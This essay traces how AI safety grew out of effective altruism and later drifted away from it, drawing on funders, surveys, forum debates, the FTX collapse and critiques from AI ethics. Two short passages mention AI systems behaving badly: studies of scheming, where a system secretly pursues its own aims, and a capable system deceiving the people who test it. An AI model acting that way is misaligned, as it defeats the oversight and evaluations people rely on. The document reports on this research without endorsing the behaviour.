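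But Tyndall always had a rival to keep out, whereas Open Philanthropy spent much of its money on getting its cause into computer science, including at Berkeley. Karnofsky also announced the reversal himself and said he had misjudged the issue, as a funder who had simply been persuaded by new arguments would have done. He may also have been right that no field studied the problem. So effective altruists did expand into new territory, but the evidence that they did it by discrediting the people already there is weak.

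The clearest boundary-work in the three cases comes from people outside effective altruism. A founder of a cultured-meat company complained about effective altruists who start their own companies, and wanted to ask them, "what are your qualifications?" A scientist in the same field found them dogmatic, though he welcomed their money. Effective altruists partly accept the criticism about qualifications. One told the interviewers that in their movement "everybody is self-taught", citing the hedge-fund people at GiveWell, the philosophers at Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky, who left high school. He thought they had largely made up for their lack of training.

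### How a cause became a way in

AI safety needed people who wanted to work on it as well as money to pay them. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours told ambitious young people that working on AI might be among the best uses of their careers. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the classic arguments about AI risk had motivated many career changes and millions of dollars in donations. Garfinkel, a research fellow at the institute, supported the growth of AI safety but wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would tell people already doing something good to drop it.

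Moral philosophy could matter more to recruits than computer science. One graduate student in computer science told Taillandier's team that he had long rejected the case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind by thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value the lives of people who may or may not exist, and joined the field as an effective altruist.

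Conferences brought in people who had not taken this path. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico as a landmark for safe and beneficial AI. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Signing takes much less commitment than changing jobs, so the signatures are evidence of sympathy rather than of membership in the community.

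The most detailed study of the route into the field is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton University. Ahmed's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) explains that they started in the spring of 2022. They read the founding texts of existential risk studies and traced their links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They then identified the research, fellowships, institutions and community projects that funders supported, and described the results. They took the term "epistemic culture" from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied how communities make knowledge and pass it on.

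They concentrated on four sites. The first is online community-building, by which they mean web forums and career advice. Someone who has read *Superintelligence* looks for people to discuss it with, finds the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum, and may then find a job through 80,000 Hours. This person picks up ideas, acquaintances and a career plan, roughly in that order. The second is forecasting. Organisations hire forecasters to predict when an AI model will reach a given score on a test. When a model gets there early, some people in the field take it as proof that safety work is falling behind and needs more money. Forecasting therefore spreads a sense of urgency as well as information about progress.

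The third site is safety research itself, from which newcomers learn which problems count: alignment, watching for unexpected abilities in larger models, and making systems robust to rare disasters. Ahmed also lists a catch-all category, "systemic safety", covering privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias, so the research agenda is more open to present harms than its reputation suggests. The fourth site is the prize competition, with up to $1 million shared among the winners. Organisers increasingly held these contests at academic computer science conferences, where students who had never heard of effective altruism could start working on its problems to win a prize.

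Ahmed found that most advocates of AI safety came from communities built around effective altruism, existential risk or longtermism, but that a growing number of newcomers, like those students, had no such ties. These newcomers still had to go through institutions that those communities had shaped. The complaint about the Alignment Forum describes the same problem on a smaller scale, but these institutions affected grants and careers as well as access to readers. Ahmed's finding also means that a person can take part in an epistemic culture without sharing the collective identity of the people who built it.

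Ahmed's study is better evidence of what these institutions offered than of what newcomers took from them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography, but Ahmed describes mostly reading texts and following funding. She later turned to interviews with members, and the announcement of a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz said it would include preliminary findings from them. The study leaves open whether newcomers had any way around the EA-shaped institutions, which the interviews may help answer.

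Some of her descriptions would also surprise the people described. She counts LessWrong among "EA web forums", although many of its users are not effective altruists. She also says that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit reflected fears about a future hundreds of years away. Many people in the field expect the danger within a decade or so, and therefore treat the work as urgent. An outsider may group people in ways they would not choose, but the mistake over timing matters because a person who expects catastrophe in her own lifetime can work on AI safety without caring about the far future.

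A LessWrong thread linking to the paper attracted only three comments, and the only substantial one complained that the introduction was hard to read and never got to its main point. However, members have raised worries about recruitment similar to the paper's in their own posts. The EA Forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who leave confused by the arguments and "walk away regardless believing the conclusions", though its author allowed that they might still do useful work. On LessWrong, *Now What?* made fun of the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", which holds that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact, although if everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to do the research.

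Ahmed also asks whether the field could become an "epistemic monoculture" in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) put a standard list of questions to 17 people, beginning with what the first human-level AI would look like, and found the field more divided than outsiders might suppose. This gives some reason to doubt that the field is already a monoculture, but people who disagree about the future may still agree about which questions to ask, and that was closer to Ahmed's concern. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the worry and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and let others verify their claims, so that even a close-knit community would remain open to challenge from outside.

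### One movement with several causes

Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists using the 2019 EA Survey. Respondents were mostly white, male, non-religious, on the left or centre-left, between 25 and 34 years old, and living in the United States or Britain. More than 90% had a higher-education degree, and a fifth had a place at one of the world's top 20 universities. The survey predates ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, whose founder had put a lot of money into AI safety, so it is a better guide to the movement in which the field developed than to the movement today.

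Members had similar backgrounds but different priorities. Several interviewees described tension between activists and "the elite of the movement", such as Karnofsky and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. A researcher at Open Philanthropy saw "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had shifted their focus towards existential risk and a community in which not everyone had done so. Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting extinction ahead of poverty. Another interviewee, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, hoped that the change was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

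Leaders of effective altruism were largely open about their interest in AI and the far future. Karnofsky published his reasons for changing his mind, and MacAskill and Ord defended longtermism in popular books. The leaders emphasized these causes more than their followers did, but such differences are common in movements. The difference is therefore weak evidence that effective altruism has separate public and inner identities, with widely approved charity work such as bed nets serving to introduce people who would have been put off by AI and the far future.

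A broad movement can also simply have several causes. Violet Hour, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected when another member classed 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Longview as narrower than organisations concerned with poverty and animals. 80,000 Hours published a list of pressing problems, and only one of Longview's six grant areas was AI. This is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, though one can tell little from a list of causes about how an organisation divides its money and attention. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours was shifting its strategy towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

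Members who cared about poverty noticed the balance changing. One who was considering applying to an effective altruism conference in Boston asked the organisers whether it would be worth attending. They estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15% of the programme. He found that encouraging, but said he would have hesitated if there had been half as many people. Another member had heard global health workers at these conferences wonder whether "this place is really for us anymore".

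### Whether the field should leave home

Those two members were replying to *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023), a post that proposed a separation. It used overlapping circles to show how AI safety, once mostly within effective altruism, was growing beyond it. The movement could keep building up AI safety or let it become a field of its own, and Barnes leaned towards the second. AI safety would grow among AI and machine-learning researchers, while effective altruists developed other causes and the general project of working out how to do good. Effective altruists would then be one group of contributors to AI safety among many, as they already were in animal welfare and global health. Barnes labelled all this "rough speculation".

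Money explains why this comparison appealed to people. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* put effective altruist spending on global health and development at $400 million in 2021, which is well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion given worldwide in development aid for health. A malaria researcher who falls out with effective altruists therefore loses very little, because nearly all of her colleagues and funders are outside the movement. A few years ago, an AI safety researcher who fell out with them might have lost most of her colleagues and funders. She could therefore have had much more reason to keep quiet about her irritation with the movement than an equally irritated malaria researcher.

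Another commenter compared effective altruism to a university, which students leave once they have learned what they need, and on this view Barnes was describing something like graduation. Others suspected that many people working on AI safety had never really been effective altruists, because they were just afraid of a threat in the near future and did not weigh all causes impartially, as effective altruists are supposed to. AI safety's connection to effective altruism also kept some recruits away. One person did not learn that a London conference covered AI safety until someone suggested it after a fellowship on the subject.

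Members objected for several reasons. One wanted the circles in Barnes's diagrams to overlap more, and hoped that people from animal welfare would make AI researchers consider the interests of other species. Another asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition, and warned that people who believe effective altruism is all about AI can make it so, because everyone else stops turning up. The same member said that some job-seekers were moving to AI because the funding was there, not out of conviction. In a separate discussion, a member who had come to AI safety through effective altruist principles thought it absurd for the movement to expel AI safety, its best example of recognising a problem early. Someone else pointed out that separate conferences would leave AI safety people talking mostly to one another.

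Some of AI safety's separation from effective altruism was unplanned. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. It describes the earlier field as having had one donor. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups and expect a return. Barnes wanted the field to find a home among machine-learning researchers. Civil servants and investors are not quite that group, but both give newcomers ways to be paid outside effective altruism.

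### The complaint of insularity

New funders do not necessarily bring new reviewers to AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, grants and places to publish. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong or a preprint server, and some never submit them to a conference. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and donors with similar views support the main training programmes. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, has hired people from AI companies and from 80,000 Hours, Longview and Coefficient Giving. In the San Francisco area, researchers often have friends or partners at the companies whose work they are supposed to check.

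None of these ties proves that a particular result is wrong, and some are ordinary homophily, which also leads academics to marry each other. The more serious charge is that friendly readers miss mistakes. Specialists in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvented methods their field already had. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which researchers had seen what they hoped to see. They thought the danger deserved more careful experiments, and noted that most of the alarming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors.

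Some effective altruists agree. In *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*, a member blamed the "rot" he saw in the movement on wrong answers to practical questions, such as how much peer review helps people find the truth. Criticism can hurt the critic where everyone knows the funders. One co-author of a paper attacking the methods of existential risk research wrote on the EA Forum that both authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it. The quarrel was partly over whether funders would turn against them.

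Defenders of the field's independence can point to how it began. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A computer science professor had told Taillandier's team that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students. Researchers who waited for academic approval in 2005 or 2010 might have waited a long time, and effective altruists and rationalists were willing to fund work that universities would not.

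That defence has weakened as universities have become more receptive to AI safety. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to one leading training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual places, they no longer talked about rejection. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to.

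Speed is a better excuse for skipping conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest ones take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Overworked reviewers in computer science sometimes use ChatGPT to do their reviews, so papers may not get much scrutiny despite the wait. Researchers who skip conferences could still send a draft to a critic they have never met, but strangers tend to lose out to people the researchers already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said he would have to vet an unknown applicant, and "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

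## Distancing from effective altruism after the FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill. According to the New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, leaders of effective altruism recruited him as someone likely to make a lot of money and give it away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". He worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Quartz put his fortune at $26 billion in the spring of 2022. Some prominent effective altruists promoted him, and he spoke in favor of the movement in public.

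The FTX Future Fund, a branch of the FTX Foundation, opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* reports that the fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. The fund also paid for other work, such as biosecurity, but giving near the top of that range would have provided AI safety researchers with a second very large donor alongside Open Philanthropy.

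FTX's digital token collapsed on 7 November 2022. Three days later, the whole Future Fund team resigned in an open letter, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In the letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Alameda had been using FTX customers' deposits, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

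### The first statements

MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if the people involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said the community had for years stressed integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and supposed that Bankman-Fried had thought himself above them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) said in its *Statement on recent events*, published on 12 November, that the alleged conduct "has no place within our community" and that effective altruism was not about a single individual.

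Gieryn's definition of boundary-work fits both statements, although no published study has applied it to them. MacAskill and the Centre both attribute integrity to effective altruists and treat lying and fraud as foreign to the movement. Only MacAskill adds that effective altruists should reject the idea that good ends excuse bad means. Both had a strong reason to distance the movement from fraud quickly, since journalists would soon ask whether its ideas were to blame. Their response resembles the expulsions Gamson described, which activists carry out partly for outsiders to see.

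MacAskill's statement and the Future Fund team's letter, which he also signed, were meant for different readers. He posted the statement on Twitter, where customers and journalists could read it, and later copied it to the EA Forum for members who had missed it. The letter was mainly for people who had been promised money. It condemns any deception in the strongest terms but never mentions effective altruism, so it draws no boundary around the movement. Gieryn would expect this difference, because the boundary appears when outsiders are among the readers. A simpler explanation is that grantees mostly wanted to know about their grants.

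MacAskill blamed Bankman-Fried, but he also admitted that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from ideas he himself had spent his career promoting, and said he would be ashamed if that goodwill had helped to cover up a fraud. He had once thought warnings about the misuse of these ideas were speculative, but now thought he had probably been wrong. These admissions suggest that he was not only trying to escape blame. The first person to reply on the Forum thought his sense of betrayal was fair, but wanted him to explain his own role.

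MacAskill's own ties to Bankman-Fried crossed the boundary he was drawing. He had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund until that week. Another reply quoted a profile by Sequoia, one of FTX's investors, saying that he had offered Bankman-Fried a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism at about the time Bankman-Fried started Alameda. Alameda's co-founder had just been the Centre's president, although she and many others broke with Bankman-Fried in 2018.

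### Whether he reasoned like an effective altruist

Critics thought that Bankman-Fried had applied the movement's principles rather than abandoned them. MercatorNet's *Back to virtue?* reports the view, disputed by Peter Singer, that his misconduct reflected a fundamental flaw in effective altruism. Violet Hour's Forum post *FTX, 'EA Principles', and 'The (Longtermist) EA Community'* (2022) also examined philosophical weaknesses that the fraud had exposed.

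The critics' case starts with Bankman-Fried's career. In the Sequoia profile, MacAskill tells the young Bankman-Fried that he can often do the most good by making as much money as possible and giving it away, and Bankman-Fried recognises this as applied utilitarianism. This is good evidence that effective altruism helped shape his choice of work, but poor evidence about the fraud, since many people earn to give honestly.

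Sam Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is more troubling. Risk-neutral investors care only about the average result of a bet, not how widely the results vary. *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) recalls an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49% chance of wiping out everything. The expected number of worlds after one bet is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, slightly better than keeping the world we have. After ten such bets it is about 1.22, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840. A person who cares only about the average accepts every time and almost certainly ends up with nothing. Bankman-Fried hesitated over his answer, but he did apply risk-neutrality to much more than investments.

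A commenter on the Future Fund letter thought that his answers to questions like this were on the edge of what the general public would accept, but within what effective altruists had accepted until that month. Effective altruists use expected value to compare causes, which is one reason some of them put a small chance of preventing extinction ahead of a certain benefit to the poor. Karnofsky had already argued in an essay that effective altruism is about maximising and that maximising is perilous. MacAskill linked to this essay to show that leaders had warned against dangerous reasoning, but critics could equally cite it as an admission that the danger comes from something central to the movement.

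But willingness to gamble doesn't explain the theft. A risk-neutral person might stake his own company on a coin toss, but to stake his customers' savings he must also believe that a large enough benefit justifies breaking a promise. MacAskill could point to passages against such reasoning in the Centre's guiding principles and in two books published before the collapse, his own *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*, so he did not invent the rule for the occasion. Like Tyndall, he chose from several true descriptions the one that best separated his side from the other. Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk did have roots in ideas that effective altruists take seriously, as the critics say, but the movement's leading texts forbade what he did.

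Neither argument establishes Sam Bankman-Fried's motive. A former colleague from Alameda did not think effective altruism had caused his faults. She suspected that he had always been more interested in power than in doing good, but told readers to put hardly any weight on this guess.

It matters more whether effective altruists held Bankman-Fried to their standard of honesty while he was rich. Accounts in the replies to Beckstead and colleagues conflict. The critic Kerry Vaughan reported hearing from early Alameda staff that the firm had poor controls on money and did not properly distinguish its investors' funds from its own. One person who had left in 2018 called Vaughan's summary inaccurate and denied any elaborate conspiracy. Another remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, though she thought they took it as exaggeration. Someone else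 asked around among the leadership in 2021 and heard only about a bitter break-up in which the people who left felt cheated.

A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that almost every leader he had talked to told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. None of them had expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone accepted a Future Fund grant anyway. He explained that he was willing to take money from people who seemed immoral to him, that doing so left other donors with more to spend elsewhere, and that he expected this money to come with more freedom. But he steered Lightcone away from a longer-term loan.

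If he remembered correctly, some leaders held the standard in private but did not enforce it in public until the money was gone. When people apply a standard to their allies before it is convenient, we have a reason to think they are doing quality control. The statements of November 2022 came too late to provide that reason, even if everyone who wrote them was sincere.

### Expelling him, reforming the movement, dropping the name

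Effective altruists responded to the scandal in several ways that outsiders easily confuse. Within a day of the bankruptcy, the Centre distanced the community from Bankman-Fried's alleged conduct. In the discussion of the Future Fund letter, one member wanted to go further and ban him from the Forum and the movement's events. People who respond this way can still think effective altruism itself is sound, because they blame someone who ignored its principles.

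Reformers wanted effective altruists to keep counting Sam Bankman-Fried as one of them so that the community would take responsibility. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, posted on the Forum in April 2024, calls him "one of our own". It argues that because effective altruists had taken his money and held him up as an example, they owed an account of whatever they had contributed to the crime, as a matter of accountability rather than public relations. In *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*, the Forum user burner thought that the community was already overcorrecting.

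Other people stopped using the name. Matt, an effective altruist, wrote in an essay that had reached the Forum by April 2025 that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 now said they were "EA-adjacent". They might also leave the Forum and talk only about AI safety. He didn't mind if people quietly dropped the name, but he objected when well-known figures, including two at Anthropic, answered direct questions as though they hardly knew the movement. He argued that interviewers ask such questions because they already know about the connection, so an evasive answer makes it look worse. He suggested that people could say they were involved for several years, still sympathise with the core ideas, and see their present work as separate.

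The staff who run the Forum had made fun of the term too. In an April Fools' post, *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*, they announced that they worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but were not really members of the community and had deep disagreements with it, beginning with its choice of fonts. One reader replied that he was "EA-adjacent-adjacent". The joke works only if members recognise people they know, so calling oneself "EA-adjacent" must have been common.

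One person can combine these responses or reject some of them. MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried and promised to think about what should change, but kept calling himself an effective altruist. During the argument over the term, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda said in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he was still an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent". He considered FTX a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but thought it had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good.

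Matt attributed the evasions mostly to trauma. Effective altruists had watched a student philosophy club become a global movement with over $40 billion behind it, then lost more than half of that money in a few days. He thought this had convinced them that the whole world blamed them. His readers offered less dramatic explanations. One had become "EA-adjacent" before FTX collapsed, after prominent members gave what she considered an extremely weak response to her worries about Scott Alexander. She also thought that outsiders couldn't tell the movement's factions apart, and compared members to a liberal Episcopalian talking to someone whose only idea of a Christian is a Mormon. Another suggested that staff at Anthropic simply disagreed with many effective altruists about whether anyone should be trying to build AGI.

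Some people also hesitate to adopt a group's name when there has been no scandal. The rationalist community has long had "rationalist-adjacent" and "sorta" members, although nobody had committed a fraud like FTX's in its name. FTX's collapse may have made "-adjacent" more popular among effective altruists, but it can't be the only reason people use it.

### What members told the surveys

The best evidence on members comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that opened its 2022 survey of effective altruists before the collapse and added questions about FTX in December. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people, of whom 1,012 answered the extra questions in the main survey and 300 used a separate form. Respondents chose to take part, and very engaged members were more likely to do so.

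Respondents recalled being about half a point more satisfied with the community, on a ten-point scale, before the crisis. 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that lead the movement, such as 80,000 Hours, and 55% had concerns about the community and its norms, but only 25% had concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy. Most members had evidently accepted MacAskill's distinction between the principles and Bankman-Fried's actions, or already believed it. They were less inclined to excuse the leaders, and 31% had lost substantial trust in public figures.

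After the FTX collapse, 39% of respondents wanted the community to look very different as a result, while 42% did not. Thirty-eight percent said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. Many of these people must still have supported its principles, since far fewer respondents were concerned about the principles. This suggests they worried about how others would see them, though a loss of trust in leaders could also explain their answers.

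Satisfaction with the movement fell modestly after the collapse. According to *EA Survey 2022*, the average was 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, but 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. A smaller survey of 398 people between December 2023 and January 2024 found an average of 6.77. The average recovered to 7.11 in the full 2024 survey, in which 86% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years. None of these surveys could reach many of the people who had left in disgust. One reader estimated that about 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022.

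In the small follow-up group, the most common change reported since the collapse was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which 31% had done. Only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them, and 4% had stopped working on any of its projects. One would expect this if members drop the name mainly to keep their standing with outsiders. People who had lost their attachment to the group would be more likely to leave its projects and friendships too, but they would also be less likely to fill in the survey.

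Most outsiders had never heard of effective altruism. In a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, 12% claimed to have heard of it, but 8% claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When Rethink Priorities asked respondents to explain effective altruism, the estimate fell to between 1% and 2%, and to under 1% by a stricter standard. More people had heard of FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%).

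The scandal had not made the movement famous either. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports no dramatic rise in awareness between May 2022 and October 2023. Among the few Americans who knew of effective altruism in 2025, at least 65% viewed it favourably, but those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower. In Rethink Priorities' previous round, a survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024, nine people referred to FTX when explaining the term. All nine disliked effective altruism, and *Pulse 2024* notes that they made up over half of the people who explained the term and disliked the movement. The numbers are tiny, but they show that FTX hurt the movement's reputation among people who connected the two.

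Matt was therefore right that most of the world wasn't thinking about effective altruists. It could still have been sensible for members to worry about their reputation, because the people who decide on their jobs, grants and access are not a random sample of Americans. Awareness was highest among well-paid, highly educated people aged 25 to 45, especially those who had attended certain elite universities. A congressional aide or a journalist covering AI is much more likely to belong to that group than a typical voter is.

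### From effective altruism to "AI safety"

Members changed their vocabulary before the organisations changed. 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI more than two years after the collapse. Some local groups took neutral names, and some university groups became AI safety or "AI security" groups.

Matt attacked this trend in a second essay. He accepted that anyone building a broad alliance has good reason not to lead with an unfamiliar moral philosophy, but he worried that people who treat AI safety as the highest good will forget why they wanted it. He described an admittedly fictionalised retreat held by a renamed group, where only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan. He would once have expected about 70%. Attendees were politely puzzled by a talk on giving away part of one's income. In real life, he had also met people who had finished an introductory course on AI safety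 but seemed unaware that anyone considered AI an existential risk.

He argues that an organisation can lose its aims by playing them down to hire better people and win influence, even if it intends to use that influence for those aims later. The new staff never shared the aims, and the founders come to care about what their new colleagues respect. A reader added that an organisation might keep its aims and still fail, by spending so long gathering influence that it never uses it.

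Matt acknowledged the objection that a group calling itself an AI safety group is more honest with newcomers, since organisers had long measured their success largely by how many people they moved into AI careers. He answered that organisers had wanted people to do the most good, which for some would have meant working on animal welfare. The objection is still strong, because a student who joins a group to think about charity, and learns only later that the organisers hoped to interest her in AI, has more cause for complaint than one who joins an AI group.

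Open Philanthropy, the field's main private funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the new name better described a funder and adviser that works with many donors. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, said that a coefficient is a multiplier, "co-" suggested collaboration and "efficient" suggested effectiveness. When an interviewer asked what problem the change was meant to solve, he replied that there wasn't one. Coefficient Giving said in the official announcement that its mission remained the same.

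The evidence doesn't support counting the renaming as another departure from effective altruism. The old name didn't contain the words "effective altruism" either, and the new one alludes to effectiveness more plainly. One of the renamed organisation's funds still pays for effective altruist work on catastrophic risks. A less public change may matter more. Ozzie Gooen reported second-hand on the Forum that the team that compared catastrophic risks with one another had ceased to exist in mid-2025, with most of its members moving elsewhere in the organisation. If so, the funder gave up a specialised team for the kind of comparison that distinguishes effective altruists from other donors, though other teams may have continued that work.

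MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, tried to give the movement a purpose distinct from AI safety. He wrote that some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that effective altruists help society through the arrival of AGI by working on neglected problems beyond traditional AI safety. His examples included the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, the concentration of power, and the governance of outer space. He also wanted members to speak more bravely and worry less about public relations.

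MacAskill's plan would also draw a boundary between effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Effective altruists would look for whatever the larger field was neglecting, much as they had once distinguished themselves from ordinary charities. One member objected that a movement can do a great deal of good without being at the intellectual frontier. Another, who had been happiest in the movement between about 2015 and 2018, felt alienated because AGI had come to dominate the conversation, and the plan would give it still more attention. However, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that participation grew by 20–25% in the first year of its strategy for 2025 and 2026, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

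### Rival explanations and the trouble with timing

The FTX collapse explains the first months of distancing well, but it explains less well why AI safety people in particular moved away. Satisfaction with effective altruism fell while a survey was in progress, and members said the crisis had made them less willing to associate with the movement in public. But in the December 2022 survey, the more highly respondents rated AI and other long-term risks, the less likely they were to say that FTX had put them off associating with the movement. People who favoured global poverty and mental health were more inclined to keep their distance. If FTX had directly caused AI safety's drift, one would expect the opposite pattern.

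The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 gave people in AI their own reason to distance themselves from effective altruism. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. Reports that effective altruist ideas had motivated some directors made the label awkward for anyone who wanted to work with AI companies. A few weeks later, however, the 398 members surveyed could write in reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. Of those who did, 13% cited FTX as very important and only about 4% cited OpenAI, even though the OpenAI crisis was more recent. But the question asked about dissatisfaction rather than distancing, and people at AI companies who had already dropped the label were unlikely to answer it.

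Politics could account for the later and more public denials. One of Matt's readers pointed out that more effective altruists were near power than in 2018, and that people near power avoid saying what they think. Another replied that this would lead them to hide the label only if it already had a bad name, so politics must have combined with FTX or some other embarrassment. Republicans took office in Washington in January 2025. That spring, when Rethink Priorities read a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, 50% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats liked the idea. An AI policy group therefore had some reason to avoid the label, but there is little direct evidence that any particular group avoided it for this reason.

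Timing can't separate the effects of the FTX collapse from those of the AI boom that began in the same month. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt, and brought AI to the attention of governments, investors and students who had no connection with effective altruism. A year later, the fraud conviction and the OpenAI crisis also fell in the same month. Timing does show that FTX did not cause the reader's break with the movement over Scott Alexander, or start the change in members' priorities, which Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* traces back to 2015.

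AI safety could also have moved away from effective altruism without anyone giving up the label. If a field has 100 people, 70 of them effective altruists, and 200 people who are not effective altruists join, the effective altruists' share falls from 70% to 23%. This probably happened to some extent, given the arrival of government money and of students with no ties to the movement. Measuring the extent would require asking AI safety researchers when they entered the field and what they called themselves then and now. Surveys of effective altruists aren't enough, because they mostly reach people who are still close to the movement.

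## The separation from AI ethics

While some people in AI safety were dropping the name "effective altruist", AI ethics researchers were arguing that the field's ties to effective altruism explained much of what was wrong with it. They say companies have already released systems that misidentify dark-skinned faces, reject job applicants without explanation and depend on badly paid workers to label data. They argue that because money, researchers and legislators' time are limited, work on preventing a machine takeover leaves less for the people these systems harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

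AI safety researchers answer that the worst dangers will come from systems more capable than today's, and that work on present harms would not address those dangers. An audit can show whether a lending model treats applicants of different races alike, but not whether a much more capable system would deceive the people testing it. Some also complain that ethics researchers' demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to turn into changes to a model, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument".

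A person could accept both charges without contradiction, because the first is about who gets resources and the second is about which problems the work would solve. In public, though, the two sides became steadily less willing to concede any points to each other.

### The Wired essay

According to Time, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", warned against building ever larger models. Her co-authors included the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who also led ethical AI research at Google. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

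On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which argued that effective altruists were causing the harm they claimed to prevent. She wrote that they think AGI is probably inevitable, so they try to make it beneficial instead of stopping it. Billionaires with this goal helped to found OpenAI, whose release of GPT-3 set off a race to build larger models, and companies in the race released systems that spread hateful text and disinformation. She added that Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from effective altruist billionaires. A safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference was advertising $100,000 in prizes, with sponsorship from the FTX Future Fund, whose team had just resigned.

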